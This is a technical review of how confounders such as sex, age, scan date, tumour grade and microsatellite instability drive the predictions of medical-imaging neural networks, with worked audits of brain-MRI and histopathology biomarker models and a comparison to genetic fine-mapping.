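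In 2021, a dispute arose over a model that Price and colleagues had trained to distinguish young adults with and without a history of childhood maltreatment. From the model's weights, they concluded that maltreatment was associated with differences in the surface area and thickness of several brain regions. But the model's predictors also included socioeconomic status, cognitive functioning, psychiatric symptoms, age, gender and scanning site.

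In *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models*, Winter, Goltermann and colleagues (2021) replied that the non-brain variables probably accounted for most of the model's success. The maltreated group had lower socioeconomic status and more psychiatric symptoms, both known correlates of maltreatment. Site and age also had non-zero weights. The weights on brain regions could not rule out this explanation, because every weight depends on which other variables are in the model. A region unrelated to maltreatment can also get a large weight by cancelling noise in another predictor, as the heartbeat channel did in the earlier example.

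Including the non-brain variables has some merit, because the weight on a brain variable is less prone to omitted-variable bias when the model also includes socioeconomic status. But the weights do not show how much the brain variables contribute to the predictions. To measure that, researchers would have to remove those variables and see how much worse the model predicts.

Winter and colleagues instead ask for a model that uses only brain variables and gives consistent results across sites, ages and genders. The consistency check is essential because brain scans contain plenty of information about age and sex, which even a brain-only model can use.

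### DeepRepViz

Rane, Kim and colleagues designed DeepRepViz to find this kind of dependence. It consists of an online tool for viewing the last hidden layer of a network and a measure called the Con-score. For a concept c,

Con(c) = R² × |cos θ|.

Here R² measures how well a linear model predicts the concept from the last hidden layer, and θ is the angle between that model's weights and the weights that produce the network's output. For categorical concepts, a similar measure replaces R². The score ranges from 0 to 1. It is high only if the layer encodes the concept in nearly the same direction that the output depends on. If the two directions are perpendicular, the score is zero, however well the linear model predicts the concept.

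One study calculated Con-scores for eight candidate variables in three networks, using scans from 12,000 UK Biobank participants. The first network distinguished chronic alcohol users from non-users, though it explained only 2.6% of the variance. Sex had the highest Con-score, at 0.35, and most of the people the network classed as alcohol users were men. The second network predicted how long people took to complete a trail-making test, a timed cognitive task. It explained 6.6% of the variance, and age had the highest score, at 0.30. In the third network, which predicted sex, total brain volume scored 0.18, and the layer examined encoded none of the other seven variables.

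The Con-score is still calculated for one concept at a time. In the earlier two-unit layer, one unit held sex, the other held income plus noise, and the output depended only on sex. A linear model predicts income with an R² of 0.57, and the cosine is 0.55, so income gets a Con-score of 0.32 even though the output does not depend on it. The score for sex in the alcohol network is only slightly higher.

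Rane, Kim and colleagues point out that the score also doesn't show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, a variable through which the brain affects the outcome. Whether brain volume is a nuisance or part of the explanation depends on why someone wants to predict sex from a scan.

### The binge-drinking audit

Earlier studies had predicted binge drinking in adolescents from brain scans. Rane and colleagues tested whether the brains of middle-aged and older people show a similar signature. They compared UK Biobank participants who reported binge drinking at least weekly with those who reported never doing so. The sample had about 6,000 people, with the same age distribution in both groups. The researchers left the natural correlation between sex and binge drinking, about 0.23, in place.

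A 3D ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on videos, was trained on five different splits of the data and averaged 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The subsequent audit used 30 concepts and the outcome, with data from 1,246 people held out of training.

With ICON, the share of variance explained by sex grew from the earliest layer to the output, where it reached about 40%, more than any other variable. Once sex was in the model, binge drinking explained essentially no additional variance. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave appreciable scores to binge drinking and to several health variables, including body mass index and a history of addiction. An auditor using only the probe could not tell whether the network had found a sign of drinking or only a sign of sex.

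The outcome's near-zero share is the most informative of these results. Because sex enters the regression first, this share measures how closely the output is related to drinking among people of the same sex, and there was almost no linear relation. Consistent with this, the network was no more accurate with an entire brain scan than a guess from sex alone. If both sexes and both drinking groups are equally common, a correlation of 0.23 between sex and drinking makes that guess right (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5% of the time.

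As a check, Rane and colleagues drew a second sample of about the same size in which sex was uncorrelated with drinking, and retrained the network with the same settings. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing had gone. The remaining 3.3 points could come from a weak signature of drinking, from some other correlate such as smoking, or partly from chance. With about 1,200 test participants, the standard error of an accuracy is about 1.4 points. (The paper gives a spread of 0.5 points, but that is the variation between the five networks.)

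The retraining is good evidence that the first network relied mainly on sex. It is weaker evidence that ICON was right and the probe wrong, because both methods ranked sex highly and balancing the sexes does not test body mass index or addiction. ICON assigns shared variance to the strongest variable, so some of the variance it assigned to sex could belong to a weaker correlate. Relating the output to body mass index separately in men and women would test this.

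Rane and colleagues also trained a network with a different architecture, the Simple Fully Convolutional Network (SFCN), from scratch on the first sample. Its accuracy was 61.2%, and sex again had the largest share at the output, about 46%. The shortcut therefore seems to come from the data rather than from one particular network.

### The brain-age audit

The brain-age gap is the age a network predicts from a person's brain scan minus their actual age. Researchers hope a positive gap indicates accelerated ageing caused by disease. If the predictions depended on scanner settings or social position, the gap would partly measure those.

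Rane and colleagues trained an SFCN to predict age from the scans of 10,000 people with no neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. On 5,000 other participants, its average error was 2.89 years and its R² was 0.75. At the output, ICON attributed about 77% of the variance to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. Scanner variables explained a noticeable share of the variance only in the early layers. When training began, they accounted for most of the small share that was explained, but age replaced them as the network improved.

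The linear probe gave a very different ranking. After age, employment status scored highest (0.360), followed by sex (0.108), reaction time (0.082), household income (0.072) and systolic blood pressure (0.072). Age can account for such scores. Blood pressure had a correlation of about 0.4 with age, so age alone would give it a score of about 0.4² × 0.75 = 0.12 at the output, more than its actual score.

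Because age enters first at the output, the 77% for age is essentially another measure of the network's accuracy. It would be just as high for a network that estimated age equally well from a scanner artefact. The useful finding is that the recorded concepts explain very little of the prediction beyond age.

The unexplained 22% is variation in predicted age among people of the same age, known as the age-adjusted brain-age gap. Rane and colleagues take it as a sign that the concept set is inadequate. The set's obvious omission is anatomy. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, studied brain-age networks in 1,855 people from Leipzig. For each person, they mapped how much every point in the scan raised or lowered the predicted age, then correlated the totals for each region with anatomical measurements. The volume of the ventricles, the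 fluid-filled spaces that widen with age, had the strongest correlation, at 0.69. Cortical thickness and cerebellar volume also correlated with the maps.

None of these measurements is among the 30 concepts, so differences in anatomy between people of the same age could account for part of the 22%. But Hofmann and colleagues correlated the markers one at a time, and these markers all change with age, so the results cannot show which markers the networks relied on. Some of the 22% may also be random error that differs from one trained network to the next.

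If the gap is what matters, it makes sense to compare each concept's share with this remainder rather than with the whole output. Scan date had the largest of the small shares, explaining 0.4% of the output's variance. That is nearly 2% of the variance in the age-adjusted gap, or a correlation of about 0.13. Researchers who scanned patients in one year and controls in another should adjust for scan date.

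### Checking the brain-age results

Rane and colleagues took each method's five highest-ranked concepts at the output, excluding age. Two concepts were on both lists, so there were eight to check with two tests.

In the first test, which the researchers call matched resampling, they drew two groups of equal size and age distribution from 16,661 people outside the training set. In the control group, the concept kept its natural correlation with age. In the balanced group, all categories of the concept were equally common within each two-year age band, which removed the correlation. For sex, this meant equal numbers of women and men in each band. If the network used sex as a stand-in for age, its average error should be larger in the balanced group. The researchers accepted a pair of groups only if the balanced group's remaining correlation was below 0.03, the ages matched closely and each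 group had at least 200 people.

The second test used the generalised covariance measure to check whether the prediction was related to a concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. It included the 3,738 people with complete records. In both tests, a result counted as significant only if the largest p-value from the five trained networks was below a Bonferroni-corrected threshold, which was 0.0083 for resampling and 0.00625 for the generalised covariance measure.

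| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error (years) | Conditional test, χ² | Largest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 | 0.001 | not possible | 89.30 | below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | 19.15 | below 0.001 |
| Alcohol frequency | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | 28.99 | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | 1.87 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | 10.89 | 0.0065 |
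| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | 8.06 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | 2.40 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | not possible | 6.41 | 0.15 |

None of the six changes in error was significant. The largest was a decrease of 0.069 years (25 days), whereas reliance on the concept should have increased the error. The conditional test found a dependence for three concepts, the ones ICON ranked highest after age. Neither test found evidence of reliance on income, sex or employment status, the concepts that only the probe had ranked in its top five.

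However, resampling would have detected only a strong dependence. Suppose the network added 0.75 years to its estimate for every standard deviation of a concept whose correlation with age is 0.3. At this network's accuracy, removing the correlation would raise the average error by only about 0.1 years. Detecting that reliably would take more than 10,000 people in each group, which the pool could not supply. An effect three times as strong would raise the error by about 0.3 years, which would take about 1,000 people per group to detect.

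Resampling could hardly have found anything for alcohol frequency or table position. Their probe scores show almost no linear relation to predicted age, so there was little correlation with age to remove. A network can depend on a variable without using it as a stand-in for age, but this test is not designed to detect that.

The conditional test is far more sensitive than the resampling test. The same effect of 0.75 years per standard deviation would produce a χ² of about 180, twice the highest value in the table. The observed value for sex was 2.40, so the conditional test gives much better evidence than resampling did that the network made little use of sex beyond what age and the other concepts explain.

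The evidence on employment status, the concept that the probe ranked first, is weaker because the researchers could run only one of the tests on it. The conditional test found no significant dependence. The researchers could not confirm this with a balanced sample, because the youngest age bands contained no retired people. An auditor could still try resampling within the ages at which many people work and many are retired, but the sample would be smaller.

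The close agreement between ICON and the conditional test depends on the significance threshold. Blood pressure narrowly missed it, with a largest p-value of 0.0065 against a limit of 0.00625. Its average χ² of 10.89 would give a p-value of about 0.001 in a single test. Dividing χ² by the number of people gives a rough measure of the strength of the dependence, as the share of the remaining variance in the predictions that the concept accounts for. This share is about 2.4% for scan date, 0.8% for alcohol, 0.5% for reaction time, 0.3% for blood pressure and 0.2% for income. There is no clear break between the significant concepts and the next two, blood pressure and income. Blood pressure was also fifth on both methods' lists, so counting it as significant would support the probe's list as well as ICON's.

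The agreement was also partly expected, because ICON and the conditional test both measure what a concept adds once age is known. The conditional test does not depend on the order in which concepts enter, and it can adjust for non-linear relations. But it adjusts for only seven of the other 29 concepts, so the dependence on alcohol, for instance, might come through tobacco use.

The dependence was strongest for scan date, and resampling could not test it either because some combinations of age and date were missing. Scanner drift would explain the dependence, but ordinary ageing might too. UK Biobank recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010, so someone who joined at 40 was at least 44 by 2014, when the scans in this audit begin. Yet the recorded ages start at 40, which suggests that they are ages at recruitment. If so, people with later scans had aged longer since joining, and an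 accurate network would predict higher ages for them than for people with the same recorded age but earlier scans. Repeating the audit with age on the day of the scan would show whether any dependence remains.

### When adjustment goes too far

High blood pressure damages small blood vessels in the brain. Suppose a network detects this damage, and blood pressure explains 36% of the variance in it. An auditor who sees this large share might call blood pressure a shortcut and remove everything it predicts from the network's output. That would remove 36% of the variance in a real disease signal. The concept score would be correct, but the auditor would have mistaken a cause of the disease for a nuisance variable.

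*Sex is a defining feature of neuroimaging phenotypes in major brain disorders* similarly objects to routinely adjusting for sex. Adjusting for a covariate removes only noise when the covariate is unrelated to the groups under study. But if sex is intrinsically related to a disorder, adjusting for it can remove part of the real difference between patients and controls. Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues likewise say that variance associated with age could be signal, noise or both.

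This objection is a weak defense of the binge-drinking network. If men drink more and drinking changes the brain, adjusting for sex would remove some of the effect of drinking, but men who binge would still differ from men who never do. Within each sex, the network's output showed almost no difference between people who binge and people who never do.

Adjustment can also create a correlation between unrelated variables. Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues give a possible example from UK Biobank. Waist size and brain activity during a task were not significantly correlated (p = 0.28) until the analysis adjusted for head motion (p = 0.0014). Both variables may affect how much people move in the scanner. Among people who move equally, those with one reason to move are less likely to have the other, so the two become related. This is called Berkson's paradox.

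The paradox is a problem for the advice to include every recorded concept in an audit. Suppose that a network's output measures the condition of the brain, b, and that the auditor has records of education and of a cognitive test that depends on both:

test = b + education + noise.

All three terms on the right have variance 1 and are unrelated, so education is unrelated to the output and its marginal R² is correctly zero. But among people with the same test result, those with more education tend to have brains in worse condition, and the partial correlation between education and the output, controlling for the test, is −0.5. With the test in the model, ICON and unique R² would both attribute 17% of the output's variance to education. A joint method can therefore produce a false positive that a univariate score avoids. Rane and colleagues' concept set includes several cognitive tests, so the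 audits would be worth repeating without them.

Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2026), in *How covariate control can bias our insights into brain architecture and pathology*, measured the effects of covariate adjustment in simulations where they knew the right answer. They used the scans of 183 stroke patients and a standard method that relates damage at each point in the brain to a patient's test score. They chose a small sphere in the brain, which a good analysis should find, and lowered the score of every patient whose lesion touched it.

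When only the lesion affected the score, adjusting for age, sex or high blood pressure made no significant difference. Adjusting for lesion volume cut the median number of significant points from 584 to 11. Large lesions are more likely to reach any given region, so adjusting for volume also removed much of the information about location.

In other simulations, age, sex or high blood pressure also affected the score, which is the situation adjustment is meant for. Adjusting for the variable produced more significant points, but the share that were correct did not change. The overlap measure improved only for age. Adjustment mostly strengthened results in regions where damage was negatively correlated with the covariate and weakened them where the correlation was positive. When Sperber and colleagues shuffled the scores so that no region mattered, adding any of the covariates increased the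 number of points with false evidence of an effect.

These simulations adjusted for one variable at a time and mapped lesions rather than auditing a network, so their effect sizes do not apply to concept scores. The problem with lesion volume is still relevant, because an auditor may also adjust for a variable that is nearly inseparable from the signal. Head size or total brain volume could be such a variable in an audit of a network that detects brain shrinkage.

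Sperber and colleagues recommend that researchers justify each covariate and report results both with and without adjustment. *The effects of genetic and modifiable risk factors on brain regions* ran every model both ways for 161 risk factors in 39,676 UK Biobank participants, adjusting for age, sex, their combinations and head size. An auditor can do the same with a concept set by leaving out one suspect variable at a time. If a score changes sharply when the auditor removes blood pressure, deciding which version is right takes medical knowledge, because the answer depends on whether blood pressure is a nuisance variable, a cause of the disease or a consequence of something the network detects.

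## Evidence from molecular biomarker studies

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tumour stained with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. The choice of treatment often also depends on a molecular test, such as one for a mutation in the gene BRAF. These tests can be slow and expensive, so researchers train neural networks to predict the results from a scan of the stained slide. They usually train a separate network for each molecular marker, and take good accuracy on new patients as a sign that the marker has its own visible effect on the tissue.

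The network is trained to predict the marker itself, whereas a concept in a probing study is not a training target. It is still unknown which tissue features the prediction depends on, because training rewards using any feature that occurs with the marker, including one that a different mutation causes. Accuracy for a single marker is therefore a univariate result, like a probe's score. It shows that slides contain information about the marker, but not that this information goes beyond what other markers and the tumour's general appearance account for.

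### Thousands of markers, one at a time

Arslan, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers*, applied this approach to 4,031 markers in 32 types of cancer. They used slides from 8,890 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection. For each marker they trained three networks from scratch, each tested on a different third of the patients, for a total of 12,093. Half of the networks had an AUC of at least 0.644, a quarter reached 0.719 and the top 5% exceeded 0.834. The average AUC was 0.636 for mutations and 0.742 for markers that hospitals already use routinely.

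Performance did not seem to depend on the number of patients, how common the marker was or the share of tumour cells in the slide. Arslan and colleagues took this as a sign that many markers are inherently predictable from the tissue's appearance. Their checks make some artefacts less likely, but none holds another marker fixed. They suggest that mutations in the gene TP53 may be predictable because tumours with them tend to have very abnormal-looking cells.

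A single visible trait can make many genes predictable. Hypermutated tumours, which often have a defect in DNA repair, accumulate mutations throughout the genome. Suppose that 25% of tumours are hypermutated, and that a certain gene is mutated in 40% of these and in 5% of the others. A network that recognises hypermutated tumours perfectly, but detects nothing specific to the gene, flags 73% of the tumours with the mutation and 17% of those without it. For a yes-or-no prediction like this,

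AUC = 0.5 + (0.73 − 0.17)/2 = 0.78.

The network would reach an AUC of 0.78 for every gene with this pattern, within the top quarter of Arslan and colleagues' results. Its AUC among hypermutated tumours alone would be 0.5, the same as guessing. In endometrial cancer, where hypermutation is common, Arslan and colleagues predicted mutations in 112 of 442 genes with an AUC of at least 0.70. They calculated these AUCs across all patients together, so it is unclear how many of these mutations have a detectable effect separate from that of hypermutation.

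This interpretation of accuracy is still common. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, concludes that they support the idea that slides contain latent molecular information. Molecular information can be decoded from slides, but this doesn't establish which markers that information is about.

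### Accuracy within subgroups

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, examined this problem in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They judged the networks against an ideal network that predicts a marker only from that marker's own effects on the tissue, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

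They first measured which markers occur together, using odds ratios. The figures for BRAF and microsatellite instability (MSI) in another study, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues, in *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, show how this works. MSI is a sign that a tumour can no longer repair certain copying errors in its DNA. Tumours without it are called stable. Among the 645 patients in the main test set:

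| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 96 | 81 |
| Stable | 39 | 429 |

The odds of a BRAF mutation are 96 to 81 with MSI and 39 to 429 without it, so the odds ratio is (96 × 429)/(81 × 39) = 13. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Dawood and colleagues calculated these ratios separately for each cohort. They tested each one with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if the two markers were unrelated, and controlled the false discovery rate across all pairs.

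The researchers then split the patients by a related marker, by tumour grade or by the number of tumour mutations, and recalculated each network's AUC within each subgroup. If a BRAF network responds only to the effects of BRAF mutations, tumours with a BRAF mutation should have the same distribution of scores whether or not they have MSI, and so should tumours without a BRAF mutation. The AUC would then be the same in both subgroups, apart from chance. Permutation tests, which repeat a calculation after shuffling labels at random, helped separate real differences from chance.

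The networks' AUCs often fell substantially within subgroups. BRAF networks did worse among patients with the same MSI status, and MSI networks did worse among patients with the same BRAF status. Networks that predicted oestrogen receptor status in breast cancer were less accurate for tumours with CDH1 mutations.

Grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal a tumour looks, had a similar effect. In their published replies to the journal's reviewers, Dawood and colleagues give detailed figures for TP53 in endometrial cancer. They trained two models on TCGA and tested them again on CPTAC, a separate American collection. Both models used features from TITAN, a large network pre-trained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports.

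| Model | TCGA, all patients | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all patients | CPTAC, high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one marker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts all markers together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The first model is a linear probe, a logistic regression on fixed features. Its AUC in CPTAC was close to chance among high-grade tumours alone.

Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop between collections to a change in the relation between grade and TP53. High-grade tumours had TP53 mutations more often than other tumours in TCGA, but less often in CPTAC. *Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images* (2026) notes that CPTAC also used different procedures for preparing, staining and scanning the tissue, and for identifying mutations. These differences could lower the AUC even if the network did not rely on grade. The further drop within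 CPTAC, from all patients to high-grade patients, is better evidence that the network relied on grade, because both groups come from the same collection.

Dawood and colleagues also report a TP53 model whose AUC among high-grade endometrial tumours was 0.70 in TCGA but 0.36 in CPTAC, where it tended to give higher scores to tumours without the mutation. The changed relation between grade and TP53 cannot fully explain this reversal, because all the tumours compared were high grade. Both TITAN models had AUCs above 0.5 in the same group, so the 0.36 may be specific to one model or partly due to chance.

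Comparing only tumours of the same grade may also adjust for too much, as adjusting for blood pressure did in the brain-imaging example. If TP53 mutations make tumours more abnormal, high grade is one of the mutations' visible effects. The subgroup AUC therefore measures what the network adds for a pathologist who already knows the grade.

### BRAF and microsatellite instability

Gustav and colleagues trained a single network on 731 patients to predict many markers in colorectal cancer, and tested it on the 645 patients in the table above. Its AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. MSI tumours have a distinctive appearance, often with many immune cells, pools of mucus and solid sheets of cancer cells. A network could therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by recognising MSI.

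The patient counts show how well. Of the 135 tumours with a BRAF mutation, 71% had MSI, compared with 16% of the 510 without one. Someone who knew each patient's MSI status and nothing else would predict BRAF with an AUC of 0.5 + (0.71 − 0.16)/2 = 0.78, the same as the network. The calculation gives similar results for other genes:

| Marker | AUC of the network | AUC from true MSI status alone |
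|---|---|---|
| BRAF | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| RNF43 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KRAS | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Hypermutation | 0.88 | 0.95 |

KRAS mutations are rarer in tumours with MSI, so there the prediction runs the other way, from stable to mutated.

Equal AUCs don't prove that the network uses only MSI. It estimates MSI from the slide, sometimes wrongly, and may use other features to compensate. Among microsatellite-stable tumours, Gustav and colleagues found AUCs of about 0.60 to 0.70, which suggests a weak signal beyond MSI. The BRAF estimate is based on 39 mutated tumours, so its margin of error is about ±0.10. Pathologists reviewing the images also saw small clusters of cells breaking away from the tumour's edge in some BRAF-mutated cases, mainly stable ones, which may be part of such a signal.

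Individual patients show more directly that the network relies on MSI to predict BRAF mutations. One woman's tumour had MSI but no BRAF mutation. The network correctly gave it a score of 0.99 for MSI, but wrongly gave it 0.95 for BRAF. The heatmaps for the two predictions highlighted similar areas of the tumour.

In another test, Gustav and colleagues retrained the network without the MSI labels. The AUC for BRAF hardly changed; in one cohort, it fell from 0.83 to 0.82. A network can still learn what MSI looks like without MSI labels, because recognizing it also helps predict the BRAF labels.

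Gustav and colleagues regard the appearance of MSI as an integrated phenotype that several mutations share, not as a confounder. This is right for BRAF if BRAF mutations help to cause MSI, because its appearance is then partly an effect of BRAF, but not if something else causes both. In either case, a network that confuses the two markers could suggest the wrong treatment for a patient whose tumour has only one of them. Dawood and colleagues point out that MSI predicts a good response to immunotherapy, while tumours with BRAF mutations need drugs that block the BRAF protein and related signals.

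Newer networks may still have this problem. *Spatial Transcriptomics-Guided Alignment Enhances Molecular Profiling in Pathology Foundation Model* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.760 and 0.763 for BRAF in two groups of colorectal patients. MSI status alone would give a slightly higher AUC in Gustav and colleagues' cohorts, although the two markers may be less closely linked in other cohorts. The same network reached an AUC of about 0.95 for IDH mutations in brain tumours, a result the paper links to the mutations' clear effect on the tissue. However, IDH mutations are common in lower-grade gliomas and rare in glioblastomas, so a network could achieve a high AUC in a mixed sample just by recognising the tumour type. Calculating the AUC within each type would show how much the network adds beyond that.

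### Simple baselines

A network can also be compared with a prediction from information that doctors already have. The University of Warwick's press release *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the networks in Dawood and colleagues' study scored just over 80% on certain markers, while tumour grade alone scored about 75%. If these scores are AUCs, the study's main measure, guessing would score 50%, so grade alone achieves about five sixths of the networks' improvement over guessing.

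This comparison shows how little the network adds in practice, but not what information the network uses. Two predictors can be equally accurate for different reasons, so a network that ignored grade might still be 80% accurate. Researchers could put the network's score and the grade into one regression and measure how much each adds beyond the other, as unique R² does for concepts.

*Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images* compares its network with a different baseline, one that uses only the tumour type. The network predicts mutational signatures, the characteristic patterns of mutations that processes such as faulty DNA repair leave in a genome. Some signatures are typical of certain cancers, so a network could predict them fairly well just by recognising the organ. In a sample of 7,063 tumours, the network identified the main signatures better than the baseline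 did in 19 of 29 tumour types. For the other ten, there is no evidence that it detected anything beyond the tumour type. Even in the 19, it might predict one signature by detecting another that often occurs with it.

### The reviewers' objections

In the published reviews of Dawood and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the networks they had chosen, since other researchers had reported good results when predicting several markers at once. Dawood and colleagues responded by adding the TITAN models. The version that predicted all markers together had the same kind of drop within subgroups, so the problem is not limited to one architecture or to training on one marker at a time. That version did transfer better to CPTAC, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.61, so training on several markers may still be worthwhile.

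Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations might explain the results. Dawood and colleagues compared breast cancer patients with and without each marker and found that the groups differed little in age and sex, at most moderately in race, and more in grade. When they repeated the analysis with 717 White patients, the AUC for oestrogen receptor status was 0.85 overall and 0.66 among grade 1 tumours, so racial differences cannot account for the drop.

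Separate models trained within each grade had an AUC of about 0.73 for TP53 in breast cancer, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on all grades. This is weaker evidence than testing one model in different subgroups, because each separate model was trained on fewer patients, which could itself lower the AUC.

One reviewer asked why an oncologist would accept a 90% accurate prediction of receptor status when a standard laboratory test is available. Dawood and colleagues agree that the networks should not replace such tests. They think the networks could be useful for choosing which patients to test first, for studying old samples with little tissue left, and for research.

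The reviewers also asked for a method that accounts for the links between markers. Dawood and colleagues replied that their aim was to diagnose the problem, and that removing it would probably require data covering many more combinations of markers. This is difficult because some combinations are rare. In the BRAF table, only 39 of 645 patients had a BRAF mutation without MSI, and for rarer mutations there may be almost none. In the same test set, only three tumours without MSI had a mutation in the gene BMPR2, far too few to tell whether that mutation has a distinct appearance.

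### Race, age and sex

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, found that neural networks can also recognise a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. The published version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, used chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and images of the spine and hand. To explain the result, the researchers tested how well possible confounders could predict race on their own. Such tests can rule out a single strong correlate, but many weak ones together might predict race much better than any one alone.

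In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) tested how well a network could predict demographics from heart ultrasound videos, using data from two Californian hospital systems. A network trained at Stanford predicted sex at Cedars-Sinai with an AUC of 0.85 and age with an average error of about nine years. Its AUCs for race were only 0.63 to 0.71.

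They then made training sets in which race and sex were correlated to a chosen degree, keeping the number of videos the same. At 50%, White and non-White patients had the same mix of men and women. At 80%, 80% of White patients were men and 80% of non-White patients were women. At 100%, all White patients were men and all non-White patients were women. They did the same with age, divided at 65. As the imbalance grew, the AUC for race rose from 0.53 to as much as 0.85, about as high as the AUC for sex or age. In the reverse experiment, changing the racial balance had little effect on the prediction of sex or age.

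A variable correlated with race can therefore make a network appear to recognise race with almost any accuracy, provided the test data have the same imbalance. This does not establish that sex was the main source of the network's accuracy in the original data, where 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men. Balancing the sexes lowered the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57. Illness may also have contributed, since a regression that used only the patients' other diagnoses predicted race with an AUC of 0.62, similar to that of the network trained on Cedars-Sinai videos. As with tumour grade, similar accuracy does not prove that the network used the same information.

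These experiments used networks trained to predict race, so they do not show whether a disease detector uses race. To study that question, Glocker and colleagues went beyond the probes described earlier and trained one network to predict race, sex and disease together from chest X-rays. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of a probe on the ordinary disease detector, so the detector encoded race much less clearly than it could have. They also plotted the detector's last hidden layer along its main directions of variation. Patients with and without disease separated clearly, but there was no obvious pattern by race or sex.

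The detector's scores for fluid around the lungs differed slightly for Black patients, and it detected the condition less well in them even after the researchers balanced the test data for age and disease frequency. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the detector used race, but they warn that their plots could miss a weak relation. Later work compared many networks, somewhat as Brown and colleagues did in their shortcut testing. Silicon Republic's *Study claims AI can be racially biased with medical images* (2024) reports that the networks best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This makes it more plausible that networks use demographic information, although networks that encode race more strongly may also differ in other ways.

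### Credible sets in genetics

Geneticists have long dealt with the same problem. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to occur in the same people. A genome-wide association study tests each variant separately for association with a disease. If one variant affects the disease, its neighbours are usually associated with it too, so the study flags a whole region.

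If the causal variant has a test statistic of z, a neighbour whose correlation with it is r has an expected statistic of about r · z. The usual significance threshold is 5.45, which corresponds to a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸. With z = 8, every neighbour with a correlation above about 0.68 is likely to pass the threshold.

Fine-mapping tries to narrow down the region. In its simplest form, it assumes that exactly one variant in the region is causal and that all are equally likely beforehand. In a large sample, the probability that variant j is the causal one is then approximately

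P_j = exp(z_j²/2) / Σ_k exp(z_k²/2),

where the sum covers all the variants in the region. The analyst ranks the variants by this probability and adds them to a list until their total reaches 95%. The list is called a 95% credible set. For a region with four variants:

| Variant | z | Passes the single-variant test | Probability of being causal | In the 95% credible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | yes | 60% | yes |
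| B | 7.9 | yes | 27% | yes |
| C | 7.8 | yes | 12% | yes |
| D | 6.4 | yes | below 0.01% | no |

The single-variant tests flag all four. The credible set excludes D, and leaves open which of the other three is responsible.

Many regions contain more than one causal variant. SuSiE, a widely used fine-mapping method, models the total genetic effect as a sum of single effects, each with its own credible set. By default, it discards a set if any two of its members have an absolute correlation below 0.5, because such a set does not identify a single signal.

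A concept audit could report its results in the same way. Suppose a network's output depends on waist circumference, which explains 9% of the output's variance, while body mass index has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.95 with waist circumference. With 500 people, a typical sample would give waist circumference a probability of about 92% and body mass index about 8%. The credible set would contain both, and the auditor would report that the output depends on one of them. With 5,000 people, the set would contain only waist circumference. Unlike the grouped version of unique R², this approach would not require the auditor to choose the groups beforehand, and the groups would become smaller as the data allowed. ICON would attribute the effect to whichever concept came out stronger in the sample, even with 500 people.

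The method suits genetics better than it suits concept audits. Modern genotyping covers most common variants in a region, either directly or by inference from their neighbours, but an audit may lack the concept that matters. The 95% probability then means little, because it depends on the true cause being among the candidates. Laboratories also measure variants with little error, whereas in an audit, unreliable waist measurements could leave only body mass index in the credible set.

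Correlations between genetic variants are mostly local, so geneticists can analyse one region at a time. In a cohort, however, age or social position may be correlated with nearly every recorded variable. Fine-mapping also works best when a few variants account for most of the effect, whereas a network's output may depend a little on many concepts. Unlike variants, concepts can cause one another, so a credible set that includes blood pressure would not show whether the network responds to the effects on the brain of blood pressure itself or of its causes.

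These problems are manageable for a single output and accurately recorded concepts, and an auditor could first try the method on artificial outputs with known causes. In the colorectal data, Gustav and colleagues found that the markers BRAF, RNF43, BMPR2, ZNRF3, hypermutation and MSI tend to occur together. An audit of a BRAF network might well return several of them as one credible set. That set would describe the network more accurately than "detects BRAF", but a doctor choosing between immunotherapy and a BRAF inhibitor would still need the molecular test.
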